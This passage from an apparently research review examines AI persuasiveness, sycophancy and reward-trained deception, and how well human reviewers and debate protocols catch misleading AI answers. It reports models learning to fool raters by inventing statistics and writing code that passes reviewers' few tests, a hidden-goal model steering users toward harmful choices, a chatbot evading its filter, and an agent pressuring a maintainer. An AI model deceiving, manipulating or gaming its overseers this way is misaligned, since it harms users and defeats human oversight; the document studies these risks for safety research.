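Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This happened without further training, so a developer who fixed the ratings completely could still bring some of the problem back by giving the model a memory.

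Researchers have proposed remedies at several stages of training. Yang and colleagues would start with the example answers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues would rebalance the preference data so that it doesn't favour agreement when users need correcting. Shapira and colleagues would subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's mistake. They prove that, in their idealised setting, the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. The method needs a program that reliably recognises such agreement, even when it is only implied. Otherwise the model may learn to get round the penalty, as the booking chatbot got round its filter.

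A simpler proposal is to have answers rated by someone other than the person who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, partly because they already believe the mistake the answer repeats.

### What the models discovered

A barrister or a salesman would recognise most of the tactics that misled people in these studies. In the reading task, Wen and colleagues' model learned to invent statistics, pick out quotations that favoured the wrong answer, and keep its argument consistent. The untrained model also invented evidence, but the evidence was often irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Flattery and encouragement are even older tactics, and the chatbot singled out susceptible users the way confidence tricksters choose their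 victims.

These studies therefore offer little evidence that people have many vulnerabilities of kinds nobody has identified. They weren't designed to find any, unlike the deliberate searches for weaknesses in games and images. But they show that a model can learn which familiar techniques work on its raters without being given a list.

The programming task came closest to producing something new. Reviewers often looked first for code likely to crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so reviewers had to rely more on their own tests. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests, but its clear layout let the reviewer spot a missing condition. The trained model's program passed only 33% of the full set but all three of the reviewer's tests. Programmers in a hurry tend to write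 two or three simple tests, a habit that would not appear in a catalogue compiled from psychology textbooks but that anyone who watched them work would soon notice.

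## How persuasive current AI systems are, and why

Models trained to win people's approval learned to mislead them as a side effect. Researchers have also told models to change people's minds, and compared their persuasiveness with that of people who persuade competitively or professionally.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues made the most demanding comparison of human and AI persuaders, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Each participant was randomly assigned a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that talked about something neutral, and did not know whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6,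 GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were instructed to persuade by giving information.

| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited online | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World-championship competitors, with research time and about 1.5 hours of live practice | 4.6 |
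| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations and a week to prepare | 5.9 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points on average, nearly three times as much as the random laypeople did. The debaters' figure comes from a pooled analysis of the three experiments. In their own experiment alone, the debaters moved people 6.0 points less than the AI models did.

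Before the second experiment, debaters received a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have said at key moments. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. The researchers estimated that no individual persuader outdid the AI. But the 56 debaters in the first experiment held only about 18 conversations each, too few to tell whether a debater who did well was highly skilled or just lucky, so the results are better evidence about experts as a group than about the best of them.

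The chat system may also have slowed the human persuaders. Nobody could copy and paste, which kept AI-written text out of the human conversations but ruled out prepared answers. Persuaders also couldn't type while waiting for a reply.

Political advertisements persuade less than AI chats. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI chats with a video of 30 to 60 seconds that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Support for the policy was 20 percentage points higher after an AI chat than in a control group, and 13.5 points higher after the video. (These figures are differences in the share of people in favour, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 0–100 scale.) The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, several times what a speaker can say in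 a minute.

The video's large effect is also a reason to be cautious about such surveys. Kalla and Broockman found that real campaign contact late in a general election persuades hardly anyone, so what paid participants say minutes after a message may be a poor guide to how they would vote.

### Real donations

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £824,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

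Most of the 14.7 pence gap came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and since nobody could give more than £1, the extra donors account for at most 6 pence of the gap.

This result shows that the AI's lead extends beyond opinion ratings. It is weaker evidence about fundraising in general, because canvassers usually meet people in person, and people part more easily with a pound an experimenter has just given them than with their own money. Participants' ratings also don't tell us much about which methods worked, because they favored the AI over the canvassers on all 14 questions about methods, from stirring emotion to explaining what a donation achieves. The researchers suspect that some of this was a general feeling of having been convinced.

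### The claim-volume explanation

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second. The debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues held one version of the AI to the debaters' pace. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length each day to

requested length = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

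where E is the debaters' average length, M is the AI's average so far and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and the AI had averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample. The researchers would then request 45 words for the rest.

At this pace the AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted version, which put it level with the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well they felt understood fell by about half as much.

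Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (measured on a logarithmic scale) also accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI. In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

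*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, had similar results. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, using 707 political issues and eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (a long, non-judgemental exchange of experiences) did worse than the simple instruction, although both have a good reputation among psychologists and campaigners.

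In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If the same had held in 2026, making 25 fewer claims would have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the actual drop was 4.2. Later claims probably add less than earlier ones, so a persuader that made 100 claims might be only slightly more persuasive than one that made 40.

### Why this is not proof

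No experiment changed only the number of claims. Limiting the AI's pace also made its messages shorter and slower, made it seem more human to participants, and may have made it seem less knowledgeable. Hackenburg and colleagues did find that persuasion was more closely linked to the number of claims than to the number of words, but the conversations they compared may have differed in other ways. A cleaner experiment would keep the length and speed of the messages fixed and vary only the number of claims.

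Other results fit the explanation less well. Chen and colleagues copied the 2025 instruction to use facts and evidence, and in their first experiment it gave no overall advantage. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, a bigger change than any of the small gains it brought to other models. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a short debate. It wrote less than its human opponents and persuaded people at least as well.

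A rival explanation is that AI systems persuade people by sounding confident. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have out-persuaded paid humans because it expressed more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on conversations from their own study. The AI persuaders used fewer emphatic words than the humans but also hedged less, and adjusting for such words did not shrink the AI's lead. Conviction, as measured by word counts, therefore doesn't explain the newer result, though it may have helped the older model.

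If the number of claims does matter, it could work in several ways. Each claim might give the listener another reason to agree. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, as Petty and Cacioppo's students did when they had nothing at stake. Only the last is clearly a vulnerability, because padding would then persuade people as well as evidence does. Someone who changes her mind because she has learned several relevant facts is reasoning well, provided that the facts are true.

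### Whether the claims have to be true

The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This difference is uncertain because there were only 13 groups, and the 95% confidence interval around the 75% runs from roughly 36% to 92%.

In individual conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds, participants had no time to check many of them.

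In the 2025 study, greater persuasiveness also tended to come with lower accuracy. An automated checker rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate when the model was told to persuade with information, compared with 78% under other instructions. To test whether false claims made the models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up. It became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. The false claims may have been a by-product of having to produce many claims, if a model uses up the good ones first.

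Political questions rarely have a right answer, which makes it hard to judge whether a change of mind was a mistake. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a quiz. Participants earned money for correct answers to two-option questions, while a chat partner steered them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for each success. Participants knew that the advice might not be helpful.

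| Direction of the advice | Followed Claude | Followed a human |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

People followed good advice far more often than bad advice, which is consistent with the view that people are hard to fool. But some of that gap reflects what they already knew. If people could answer 71% of the questions correctly without advice, good and bad advice from Claude would each have shifted their answers by about 17 points. Claude's lead over humans was also larger for wrong answers (10 points) than for right ones (3.5), though people already followed good advice at close to the maximum rate, which left little room for a lead.

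### Personalisation

Many people fear that an AI system will use what it knows about each person to choose the argument most likely to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues tested this with 900 people, who debated a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human who lacked it. Odds of 1.81 to 1 correspond to winning 64.4% of the time (1.81 / 2.81), the figure given in the paper's abstract. The 64.4% applies only to cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over humans was 22% and could have been due to chance.

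The paper originally reported that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive (p = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected a calculation error in this result in an *Author Correction* in September 2026. The corrected p-value is 0.07, and the estimated gain of 49% has a confidence interval from −3% to 128%. The experiment is therefore compatible with a large benefit from personalisation or with none.

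A far larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found a small benefit from personalization. The researchers gave models people's starting opinions and their reasons for holding them, and trained some models on further details such as age and party. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

Smaller studies still disagree about whether personalising messages makes them more persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of two experiments. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones, so personalising can make a message less persuasive if the persuader misjudges the recipient. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that results conflict because experimenters mean different things by "personalisation".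 In one experiment, a chatbot may tell people that a message is meant for them, while in another it changes the argument to suit their beliefs.

An ordinary conversation may provide most of the benefit of personalization. A participant who explains why she opposes a policy tells the AI more that it can use than her age and education would, and the AI can answer her objection in its next message. This would help explain why conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved people by about 3 points more than a fixed 200-word message from the same models. Warmth seems to affect how people feel about a chatbot more than what they do. In experiments described in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changes to a chatbot's personality and emotional language altered trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

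These experiments tested profiles built from facts in a questionnaire or a few sentences about one issue. An assistant that has talked with someone every day for months would know far more about them and have earned some trust. The small effect of a profile therefore doesn't show that Barnes was wrong to worry about long relationships.

### Giving an AI a list of tactics

If AI is persuasive because it uses known psychological tactics, giving a model a list of them should make it more persuasive. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Participants imagined themselves in situations such as buying a fitness tracker or falling out with a friend, and rated four possible choices before and after talking with a version of GPT-4o. One choice was best for them, and the others were harmful in different ways.

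A neutral version of the model tried to help. A manipulative version had a hidden goal of steering people towards one of the harmful choices. A third version had the same goal plus a list of tactics from psychology, including charm, guilt, false urgency and distraction.

| Share of decisions that moved to a harmful choice | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
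| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures on purchases, where its results section has the ones shown here.)

A hidden goal made a large difference, but adding the list had no visible further effect. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because with about 39 people in each group making three decisions each, the difference between the two manipulative versions is uncertain by at least 12 points either way. People's ratings of the choices are also inconclusive, because they shifted more with the list for purchases but less for emotional problems.

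The result also doesn't show that the tactics are useless. The manipulative version without the list had each participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the weaknesses those traits might bring. GPT-4o's training data presumably also included plenty about charm and guilt, so the list may have added no new information.

Most participants found the manipulative versions helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13% of those given the version without the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 29% of those given the version with it. The difference is only about six people, so it is weak evidence that textbook tactics can make a persuader easier to spot. The decisions were hypothetical, and participants might have been more careful with their own money.

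### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back. 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
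| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than people, but nearly all of the original change had disappeared. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The researchers had registered the original experiments in advance, but not the follow-up.

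The persuasive effect seems to fade quickly at first and then level off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect had kept fading at that rate, little more than 1% would have remained after five months, but about 14% of the AI's effect remained at that point in the 2026 study. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

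Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months can't come from participants who answered carelessly or wanted to please the researchers. That argument is reasonable for the 1.9 points that lasted. Some of the 11 points that faded could still have come from politeness, but this would explain the AI's lead over people only if participants were more polite to the AI.

A persuader that keeps returning before the effect fades, as Barnes imagined, could lose influence with repetition. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, while that of the human persuaders did not. But Claude had given bad advice on about half of the questions, and an assistant that was nearly always right would give its users far less reason to grow suspicious.

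### Outside a paid chat

Hackenburg and colleagues list several reasons why their 2026 results may not carry over to other settings. The conversations took place in text, and people may be more or less persuasive when others can see and hear them. The participants were paid volunteers, many of whom took part several times. The AI's lead held in their first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups, but people who would never sign up for such a study might react differently. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or family doctor might do much better than a champion debater.

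Getting people's attention is probably the biggest obstacle to mass persuasion. Few people will spend 14 minutes discussing tuition fees or housing policy with a chatbot unless someone pays them. For campaigns, the number of people who see a message may matter more than how well it persuades each of them. Reviewers who judge an AI system's answers already give it their attention, because reading those answers is their job.

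### Which view the results fit

So far, the results best fit the view that AI persuades through familiar techniques. Giving people more information is one of the most ordinary ways to persuade them, and the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was limited to roughly the length and speed at which debaters wrote before any coaching. An AI can outperform experts by doing more of what they already do, so its advantage isn't evidence that it has found a new kind of vulnerability.

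People also seem less stubborn than Mercier's view implies. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce a 26.5-point shift among people who initially disagreed. Listeners failed to notice inaccurate claims, which is a further problem for his view because vigilance is supposed to involve checking content. But most of the change faded within months, and people who disagree with a policy in a survey may not hold that opinion firmly.

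The idea that people have hidden vulnerabilities to persuasion remains largely untested, because the researchers mostly told models which method to use. The 2025 study came closest to an open search. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, and at each turn sent the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. Their conversations contained only about one extra claim, and at 0.3 points per claim, that explains little of the gain. The rest could come from clearer or more relevant answers, or from something nobody has described.

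Reading the conversations might help settle that question, but outsiders can see few of the later ones. The researchers have published 24 example transcripts from the 2026 experiments. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow them to share the rest, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with how much each person's views changed could be used to train a more persuasive AI system.

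## How well human reviewers judge AI systems that may mislead them

Most people in persuasion experiments have little reason to distrust their partner and lose nothing by changing their minds. A reviewer knows that the system she is checking makes mistakes, and she is paid to find them. If Mercier is right about vigilance, she should be much harder to fool. Experiments support him only in part, because reviewers who have been warned and paid still accept many wrong answers. Reviewing also makes them vulnerable in another way, since they have good reason to stop checking a system that is usually right.

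### How deference hides failure

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Researchers knew of it long before chatbots. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of software that advises doctors and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. In a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera found that the bias gets worse when people have more to keep in mind.

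Confirmation bias can add to the problem if a reviewer sees the model's answer before she forms her own view. The answer becomes the belief she tests, so she looks for facts that support it and reads unclear evidence as agreeing with it. She becomes more confident with each match, even though a wrong answer can contain many true statements. Unlike automation bias, which depends on the answer coming from a machine, confirmation bias would work just as well on a colleague's answer or her own first guess.

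A reviewer's overall accuracy can hide both biases. If a model is right 90 times in 100, a reviewer who always defers to it scores 90% and catches none of the ten errors. In general,

accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × c

where a is the model's accuracy, k is the share of right answers that the reviewer accepts and c is the share of wrong answers that she catches. Someone who catches half of this model's errors but rejects 6% of its right answers scores 89.6%, slightly less than the reviewer who never checks anything. If the model is right 99 times in 100, rejecting even 1% of its right answers costs more accuracy than catching half of its errors gains.

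Deferring to an AI system can be sensible for a user who just wants good answers, but a reviewer who defers contributes nothing, since the organisation would have got the same result without her.

### Reviewers who knew the system could be wrong

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported one of the most encouraging early results on scalable oversight: people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspected that deference to the model explained the result.

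The transcripts give little sign of this. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended with the wrong one. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the study with a stronger model, but not in a second task about long stories. Participants may have asked more about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model did any harm. But it is consistent with participants answering what they knew and copying the model on the rest.

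Someone using that strategy can beat the model without judging its arguments. Suppose she knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest, she gets 79% right. She loses this advantage once the model correctly answers every question she can answer herself.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment on questions that few participants could answer unaided. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed first, and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

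| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% |
| People who questioned the model | 69% |
| People who first read arguments for both answers | 73% |

The people who only questioned the model did significantly worse than the model alone. Those who had read both arguments did not do significantly worse than the model, but the arguments did not significantly improve performance overall.

Recchia and colleagues (2025) first released a longer version of the paper, which gives more detail on the errors. Each of the 192 participants faced exactly one question on which the model's own answer was wrong, and 72 of them got it right. The other 62% did not reach the right answer, although overall accuracy was about 71%. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on these questions, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

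Not all 72 successes came from good reviewing. In 20, the model happened to support the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies, worked out the answer by combining several replies, or both. A more consistent model would have been harder to catch.

### When research makes people surer of a mistake

Recchia and colleagues gave reviewers better conditions in the main study. They hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions in similar fields over several weeks, and paid them $17.50 a question. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants again knew it made some mistakes. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had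 written to help people check its answer.

Participants were right 73% of the time with the research questions and 74% without them. They became more confident in GPT-4's right answers than in its wrong ones. But after doing their own research, both groups were more confident in its answers than before, even the wrong ones.

Some increase was reasonable. Suppose 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. Someone who starts at 75% and finds no problem should then believe the answer with probability

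0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.81

If a reviewer's research would expose only 10% of wrong answers, finding no contradiction should raise her confidence in the answer to only 77%. When the subject is too hard for her to recognise a contradiction, failing to find one is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Some participants' comments suggest that they didn't make this allowance. One, who had found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote that they could have put its probability at 100%. Another, who hadn't understood the legal material, wrote "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. The comments support this explanation, but everyone in the two groups saw GPT-4's answer before doing research, so the experiment can't show how much the order mattered.

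Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The 106 people's scores clustered near GPT-4's own 75%, as they would if people had mostly followed it. The ten were too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random, but showing the answer first may hold back the best reviewers as well as help the worst.

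GPT-4's research questions may not have helped participants because they weren't very good. For the answers that GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of the questions would steer a non-expert towards the truth. The first 67 participants did slightly worse with the questions than without them. The other 39 did about equally well either way, but they were offered $15 for each correct answer and could take longer. Even with the bonus, accuracy wasn't much higher than the model's 75%.

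Recchia and colleagues are cautious about generalizing these results. They tested two simple procedures on two-option questions, with people working outside their own fields. Experts, or people judging a longer debate, might do better. Professionals can refuse an AI agent's demands, as a real software maintainer did in a UK test in August 2026 when an agent pressed them to accept its code.

Hiding the model's answer might not be enough to prevent the bias. If a company asks a reviewer whether its new model is safe, she can guess the model's answer, and she may believe that answer because the model is so often right about other things. Recchia and colleagues want future experiments to test whether oversight methods still work when reviewers have such expectations.

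### What reviewers learn from a poor record

GPT-4 wasn't trying to mislead anyone in those studies. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn to distrust a system instructed to mislead them. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer. The students knew only that it was "an advisor" that might be wrong. They learned the correct answer after each conversation.

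On the first four questions, the advisor was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

| Record on the first four questions | Students who switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

The students had been unsure of their answer to the fifth question, so the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, most students followed an advisor that had been wrong all four times. They knew it was often wrong, but when asked why, they rated honest error and instructions to mislead as about equally likely. A reviewer who can't tell these apart might report a dangerous system as merely unreliable.

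People hardly learned without feedback. Across the four experiments, people who were told the correct answers followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Those who weren't told followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. These figures are lower than in the table partly because later experiments ended on questions that people felt more certain about. Reviewers often work without feedback, since the organisation wouldn't need them if it already knew the answers.

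True answers had no clear advantage either. On the fifth question of the first experiment, the advisor persuaded 76% of students when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, by contrast, people followed good advice far more often than bad. The results may differ because of how much participants already knew. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people answered correctly only about half the time, and found an advantage for true answers only among participants who were already very confident in their own answer.

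Unlike professional reviewers, the students took part for course credit, couldn't consult other sources, and ended their conversations after 1.2 minutes on average. More time might have helped them, but the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study had 20 minutes per question and still missed many errors.

### Explanations that make wrong answers look right

Reviewers often see a written explanation with an AI system's answer, and a good explanation should make errors easier to spot. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested what happens when the explanation defends a mistake. They showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI answer and a short explanation by a language model. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based their rating on.

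Participants trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, but only in the roughly 65% of ratings that they based on the explanation. The paper's abstract states the finding without this limit.

| | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Rating based on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
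| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

Across all ratings, trust was about 0.4 points lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. The near tie in the first row leaves out many of the people who caught an error, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong will probably say they relied on their own knowledge. The row therefore shows that people who judge by the explanation can't tell right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show this for reviewers in general.

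More worryingly, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones on hard questions and on questions about medicine and business. These participants became more trusting, whereas Mercier expects people who can't check a claim to become more stubborn.

Wrong answers gained the most trust when the explanation cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattering or emotional explanations gained less trust in most subjects. A reviewer who watches for pushy or flattering writing would therefore miss the most effective explanations, which read like the work of a careful expert.

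Fan and colleagues dropped the explanations that another language model rated least trustworthy, so participants saw a convincing selection. Participants rated their trust but were not asked to approve or reject anything, so the study gives no false-approval rate. Wen and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence of how often reviewers approve errors, because its paid reviewers approved more of them after the model was trained with RLHF.

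### What debate adds

In all these studies, the reviewer has to find the flaw in the system's argument herself. In debate, a second system has that job. Irving and Askell hoped this would strengthen the reviewer's abilities, but early experiments had mixed results.

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people questions about a long text, with short written arguments for a right and a wrong answer to each. The arguments didn't help people choose correctly when they hadn't read the whole text. Short arguments may give an honest side too little room to answer a dishonest one.

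In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) allowed longer exchanges. Two debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story but could question the debaters and see short quotations they chose. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time in consultancy, where one person argued for an answer that was right half the time.

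Skilled liars caused most of the judges' errors in consultancy. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge in 40% of their sessions. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the decisive evidence from the consultant. An opponent who had read the same story could have quoted that evidence.

When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. This seems to be because GPT-4 lied unconvincingly, as judges accepted its wrong answers in only 13% of consultancies. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the models that out-argued champion debaters in 2026 would probably lie more convincingly.

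Debates between humans still failed in ways that better rules or stronger debaters might fix. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater hadn't used important evidence from the story. In a third, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing her mind, so the debaters couldn't respond to her final reasoning. Judges were also overconfident, as they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

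*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported more success using language models as debaters. Human judges who couldn't read the stories were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one rated most convincing. But in consultancy, judges agreed more with stronger consultants even when those consultants were wrong.

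### The choice of comparison

These experiments may overstate the benefit of debate, because they compare it with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Anyone who always defers to such a consultant scores 50%, so almost any useful procedure will beat that score. Real systems are right much more often, so deferring to them would score higher.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it would normally give. Their judges were weaker language models, not people. Debate showed no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy. It made judges more accurate when the consultant's answer was wrong but less accurate when that answer was right. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues found a similar benefit on wrong answers, without the harm on right ones. They knew of no published test with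 human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

Debate can still be useful when its judges are right less often than someone who simply defers to the model. Suppose the model is right 90 times in 100, and a judge of debates is right 84% of the time, whether the model's answer is right or wrong. She will catch about eight of the model's ten errors, but she will also reject about 14 of its right answers. That could be worthwhile when an error might do serious damage, but not when rechecking each rejected answer is more trouble than most errors would be.

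### Judges and debaters with opinions

Michael and colleagues' judges began with no strong view, since few people have opinions about a story they haven't read, but people usually bring opinions to real disputes. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, from 650 candidates. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, before and after a three-round session with GPT-4o. The researchers took the correct answers from scientific papers.

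| Judges | Correct before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. It clearly outperformed consultancy among mainstream judges, but its lead among sceptics could have been due to chance (p = 0.2). Even mainstream judges gave up a correct first answer about 60% of the time when a single consultant argued against it.

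Based on the paper's session counts, judges ended up agreeing with consultants who were right in about 84% of sessions and with those who were wrong in about 63%. Judges could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, but they still usually agreed with a wrong consultant. After debates, judges reached the wrong verdict 30% of the time, which is much better than 63% but still far too often to rely on a single judge.

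Debate also depends on the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out that a debater assigned the wrong answer may believe it, and so may not be lying in the ordinary sense. They asked four language models about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and counted an answer as a model's belief if it stayed the same when they repeated and reworded the question. The models then debated 145 of these questions, with another model as the judge.

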